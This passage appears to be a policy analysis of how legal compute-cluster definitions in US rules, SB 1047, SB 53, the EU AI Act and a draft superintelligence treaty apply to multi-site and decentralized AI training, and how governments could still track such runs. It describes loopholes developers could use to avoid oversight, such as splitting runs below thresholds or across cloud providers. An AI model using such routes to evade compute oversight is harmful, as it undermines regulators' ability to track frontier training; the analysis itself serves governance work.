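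The order doesn't specify a numerical precision. In 8-bit arithmetic, 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 50,000 H100s, or 280 racks of Nvidia's GB200 generation drawing roughly 55 megawatts.

On September 11, 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent version of the reporting requirements in the Federal Register (2024). The proposal raised the network speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s and no longer required the machines to share a data center. Companies would have reported every quarter, including on their plans for the next six months. The department estimated that zero to 15 companies were large enough to be affected. The legal database AGORA lists the proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), as never finalized.

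The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) also did not require the machines to be in a single data center, but it kept the network speed threshold at 100 Gbit/s. It would have required operators of such clusters to assess whether customers who used enough computing power to train a very large model intended to do so. The governor vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024).

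The most recent definition comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans, which the institute considers likely to cause human extinction. Any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Chips belong to the same group if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers add up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The researchers chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers, so ordinary people wouldn't break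 the rule by accident.

| Text | Network speed | Must the machines share a data center? | Size threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Over 100 Gbit/s | Yes | 10²⁰ operations per second |
| Commerce proposal (2024) | Over 300 Gbit/s | No | 10²⁰ operations per second |
| SB 1047 (2024) | Over 100 Gbit/s | No | 10²⁰ operations per second |
| Draft treaty (2025) | Over 25 Gbit/s, or joint work at any speed | No | 16 H100s |

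### Which speed the rules measure

The definitions in the three American texts don't specify whether the speed is that of one cable, one server's connection or a whole site. The distinction hardly matters inside a data center, where a single port on an Nvidia AI server already runs at 400 Gbit/s, but it matters a great deal between sites. If two sites with 1,000 servers each need 34 Gbit/s to merge their copies of a model, each server sends only 34 Mbit/s, about 3,000 times less than the executive order's threshold.

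Conversely, if the company rents one 800 Gbit/s optical channel, the connection exceeds every threshold, although the merges use about 4 percent of it. The definitions depend on installed capacity, while the training method determines how much of it the run needs. It is also unclear whether a cable between two cities counts as "data center networking". The draft treaty is more precise because it adds up the bandwidth between all the servers.

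### Would two sites count as one cluster?

A site that can perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second is a cluster under all three American definitions, however slow its link to other sites. The speed of that link therefore matters only when the sites are too small to qualify alone.

The table applies the definitions to the previous section's runs on the 100-day schedule, with merges every 100 steps at 16 bits. It assumes that each site's link has exactly the required speed and that the rules apply to the speed of the site's whole connection.

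| Run | Rated speed of each site | Link | Executive order | Commerce proposal | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 trillion parameters, 2 sites | 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 3.5 Gbit/s | No cluster | No cluster | No cluster |
| 10 trillion parameters, 2 sites | 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 113 Gbit/s | 2 clusters | 2 clusters | 1 cluster |
| 10 trillion parameters, 8 sites | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 200 Gbit/s | No cluster | No cluster | 1 cluster |
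| 72 trillion parameters, 23 sites | 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 4.6 Tbit/s | 23 clusters | 1 cluster | 1 cluster |

In the second and fourth rows, the definitions give different numbers of clusters, but this has little practical effect because the owner just files several reports instead of one, and officials can add up the figures.

The eight sites in the third row together have 3.6 times the threshold, but whether anyone must report them depends on the rule's wording. A rule's coverage shouldn't change with the number format, yet even SB 1047 would not cover these sites if the developer sent 4 bits per parameter instead of 16, because the required rate would fall to 50 Gbit/s.

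The gap is limited, though. The 72-trillion-parameter run would need more than 180 sites to bring each one below 10²⁰ operations per second. Published experiments stop at 16 to 20 sites, and adding sites makes the training less efficient.

The larger problem with the size threshold is that a single site below it can still train a very large model. All three American texts set the threshold for such a model at 10²⁶ operations. A cluster with a rated speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the size threshold, performs that many operations in 39 days if it achieves 30 percent of its rated speed. A site half as fast would take 77 days and would not count as a cluster.

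For most purposes, the executive order and the Commerce proposal covered this case with a second rule that required developers to report any model or run above 10²⁶ operations, whatever hardware they used. The order's provision on foreign customers of American cloud companies was weaker. It directed the Commerce Department to propose that cloud companies report runs that could produce models useful for cyberattacks. Until the department set its own criteria, a model qualified only if it needed more than 10²⁶ operations and was trained on a cluster that met the definition. The eight-site run in the third row would have exceeded 10²⁶ operations, but it would not have qualified because its cluster would not have met the definition.

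Under the draft treaty, all four runs would take place on covered clusters regardless of network speed, because sites that train one model together are performing a workload together. Much smaller runs would also be covered. Each INTELLECT-1 server had eight H100s, below the limit of 16, but the 14 servers at the run's peak had 112 in total. In Covenant-72B, each participant's eight B200s were equivalent to about 20 H100s, so each site exceeded the limit by itself.

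A definition based on joint work is harder to check than one based on network speed. An inspector can look up a cable's speed before any training begins, but has to know what the chips are doing to tell whether they are working together. Scher and colleagues try to reduce this problem with the low limit of 16 H100s, which they chose partly to make training across many small groups of chips difficult.

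### Rules that count the training compute

Two laws set their thresholds by the total number of operations used to train a model, so it doesn't matter how many sites the developer used or how they were connected. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) records as enacted on September 29, 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

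Splitting a run across sites usually raises the total computation, since infrequent merging wastes some of it. The scaling-law study found a 1.25-fold penalty for eight sites. If that penalty held at larger sizes, matching a centralized model trained with 10²⁶ operations would take 1.25 × 10²⁶, so the split run would still be covered.

The thresholds are far apart, however. Training the 1.05-trillion-parameter model on the 100-day schedule takes about 10²⁵ operations, which is right at the European threshold and a tenth of the Californian one. It needs about 11 racks of chips, 4 percent of what the three American cluster definitions require. Training the 10-trillion-parameter model takes about 9 × 10²⁶ operations, which exceeds both thresholds.

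SB 53 also has a threshold for the developer's annual revenue. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators raised it from $100 million to $500 million after opponents objected. Only developers above it have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, so a community project with little revenue could train a model of the same size without publishing one.

Rules that count compute by training run still need to define a run. DiLoCo sites train separately between merges, so a developer could claim that eight sites are doing eight separate runs, each with an eighth of the compute. This argument is difficult to make under the AI Act, which counts the cumulative computation used to train a model, because the sites finish with a single merged model. Other rules could rule it out by stating that sites which merge their parameters belong to the same run.

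The computation used in reinforcement learning is harder to count. The Commerce proposal included reinforcement learning in its definition of training but didn't specify whether to count the computation that generates the model's practice answers. Excluding that computation would reduce INTELLECT-2's total by four-fifths.

Regulators can also measure a site by its electricity. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, an executive order from July 2025, defines a data center project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI. At that power, a site with GB200 racks would have a rated speed of about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, nearly twice the threshold in the earlier order. The 2025 order is meant to speed up construction, but the same measure would also work for overseeing training.

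### Can governments still find split runs?

Policy analysts who have studied this mostly agree that large companies' chips are easy to track. Epoch AI argues that this is true whether the chips are in a few huge data centers or in many smaller ones that a company has connected with its own fiber. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, similarly argue that only about a dozen companies own data centers capable of training frontier models, even if the companies spread the work over several locations. Governments can follow these companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already collect data on who rents large amounts of computing power.

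The article also argues that anyone secretly building many small data centers would have to connect them with huge amounts of fiber, which requires visible construction. This is true of data-parallel training with petabit links. The argument is much weaker if the sites merge every 100 steps, because each site would then need only about six rented 800 Gbit/s channels on existing cables, even for a 72-trillion-parameter model. The conclusion still holds without new cables, because the builder would have to buy millions of chips, find electricity for them and put them somewhere.

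When a model is trained over the internet, no single company needs to own the chips. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan use "distributed" for training at several sites under one coordinating organization, and "decentralised" for training on computers that a community provides, with no central coordinator. In a fully decentralised run, participants could join without anyone's approval and the network would continue if some of them left, so there would be nobody a regulator could order to stop the run. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model completely, which no one in such a network could do. As of mid-2025, no project had become fully decentralised, but some were aiming for it.

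Epoch AI doubts that decentralized training projects will reach the frontier this decade. The largest have used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth as many as the largest centralized runs. The largest active network it found achieved 9 × 10¹⁷ effective FLOP/s, about 300 times less than a single frontier site. But decentralized runs have been growing 20-fold a year, and frontier runs only 5-fold. If both trends continued, decentralized projects would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

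Epoch AI doesn't expect the faster trend to last that long. It compares the projects with two existing networks:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers donated computing time to study proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That would be enough for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days.
- The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would pay for an AI site of about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

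From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimates that decentralized runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger and that their current growth rate could continue for three to six years. That period seems too long, because at 20-fold growth a year, even a 5,000-fold increase takes only 2.8 years. By then, frontier runs growing 5-fold a year would have reached about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, about 15 times more than the largest decentralized run at that time. The shorter period strengthens Epoch AI's conclusion.

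But the legal thresholds don't rise as the leading companies' training runs grow. If the 20-fold growth continues, the largest decentralized run would pass the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations around the end of 2026 and the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ in the second half of 2027. Regulators would then have to apply the laws to decentralized projects years before those projects could compete with the leading companies.

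Funding suggests slower growth. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the most prominent startups in the field had raised about $145 million by mid-2025. At the treaty's price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, that would buy about 4,600 H100s, 1.5 percent of the number at the largest single site. The startups mostly use other people's chips, so this doesn't limit their runs, but it shows how much they depend on contributors.

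The paper is more immediately concerned with what it calls compute structuring, in which someone avoids oversight by dividing a run among several cloud providers. Training methods that merge infrequently make this more practical. Each provider would see only part of the computation, so according to the paper, detection will be difficult unless providers share information. The volume of traffic would still be a clue. At 34 Gbit/s, each of two sites sends 367 terabytes a day, and a provider would notice a customer sending that much data to a competitor. Smaller models and longer rounds would reduce the traffic and make it harder to notice.

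*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more pessimistic. It warns that governments could lose the ability to physically detect frontier runs within a decade if split training keeps improving. It also describes the view of a critic, Mueller, that AI computing is simply distributed computing and that governing it would require unrealistic control over all computer networks. His argument is persuasive for small models, which many people can train, but less so for frontier models, because few organizations have enough chips to train them over any network. Kryś and colleagues similarly expect export controls on chips to stay relevant, because infrequent merging doesn't reduce the number of chips a run needs.

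### Limiting bandwidth

The draft treaty would let inspectors limit the bandwidth and latency between chips, or between chips and the rest of the data center, so that a facility could run finished models but not train new ones.

A limit on a site's outside connection could work in principle, because serving text takes very little bandwidth. Serving a million tokens per second, at about 4 bytes each, takes only 32 Mbit/s. At that speed, sending one 16-bit copy of a 1.05-trillion-parameter model takes six days. A limit of 25 Gbit/s would achieve almost nothing, since sending the same copy would take 11 minutes, the time of 134 training steps at 5 seconds each.

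An effective limit would therefore have to be hundreds of times lower than the speeds in the legal definitions, and it would cause problems for legitimate users. Images and video take much more bandwidth than text, and operators need to download new models and back up data. Inspectors who were already monitoring a site could approve exceptions, but a government couldn't impose such a limit on every data center in a country.

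Limits on network speed inside a site would affect training more than limits between sites, because chips within a site exchange data many times per step. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls pay more attention to networking equipment inside servers and to the speed of the chips' memory, which fits this difference. However, such restrictions would also slow down permitted work, because large models need many connected chips to answer users' questions.

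### Registries, owners and training runs

If network speed is a poor way to recognize a cluster, governments could track the chips themselves. Under the draft treaty, each country would have 120 days to submit a register of its covered clusters, listing the location, type and quantity of chips and how they are connected. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction.

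New chips are relatively easy to register because few companies make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces around 90 percent of the most advanced processors for AI chips. Chips that buyers already own are harder to register. The researchers think intelligence agencies can probably find data centers with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about data centers with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

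The number of sites a rule covers also depends on its threshold. Epoch AI's worldwide total of 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could fill at most about 310 clusters of 10²⁰ operations per second, or up to 980,000 clusters of 16 H100s. A registry of 310 clusters is a modest administrative task, while a registry of 980,000 would need something like the inspection system for nuclear material and would intrude much more on ordinary businesses.

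Another option is to count all the chips that one company controls, wherever they are. This would close the gap in the third row of the table, because the eight sites have the same owner. It would also apply to few companies. Heim and Pilz's dozen owners and the Commerce Department's estimate of zero to 15 companies are similar numbers, although they measure slightly different things.

However, the company that owns the chips may not be the one training on them, since cloud customers can train large models on rented chips. A rule based on ownership would also have to count rented chips toward the customer's total, which would require cloud providers to identify their customers and share that information. It would still miss projects like Covenant-72B, whose participants could each own as few as eight chips, far below a threshold designed for large companies.

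Requiring reports on each training run handles both cases, as long as someone is responsible for the run. The Commerce proposal would have required companies to report runs above 10²⁶ operations that they planned to start within six months. The draft treaty is much stricter. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations and require advance approval for those above 10²². Developers seeking approval would submit their training code, data and an estimate of the total computation. INTELLECT-1, which used 6 × 10²² operations, would have needed approval.

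Run reports are weak evidence on their own because regulators depend on developers to file them truthfully. A chip registry gives regulators something to check the reports against. For example, a company with a rated capacity of 10²¹ FLOP/s can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days at 30 percent of the maximum. If it reports a single run of 10²⁶ operations, about 96 percent of those operations remain unexplained. Most of them probably went to serving customers or running experiments, and the company could show records of that work. Neither the registry nor the report requires anyone to know the speed of the links between the company's sites.
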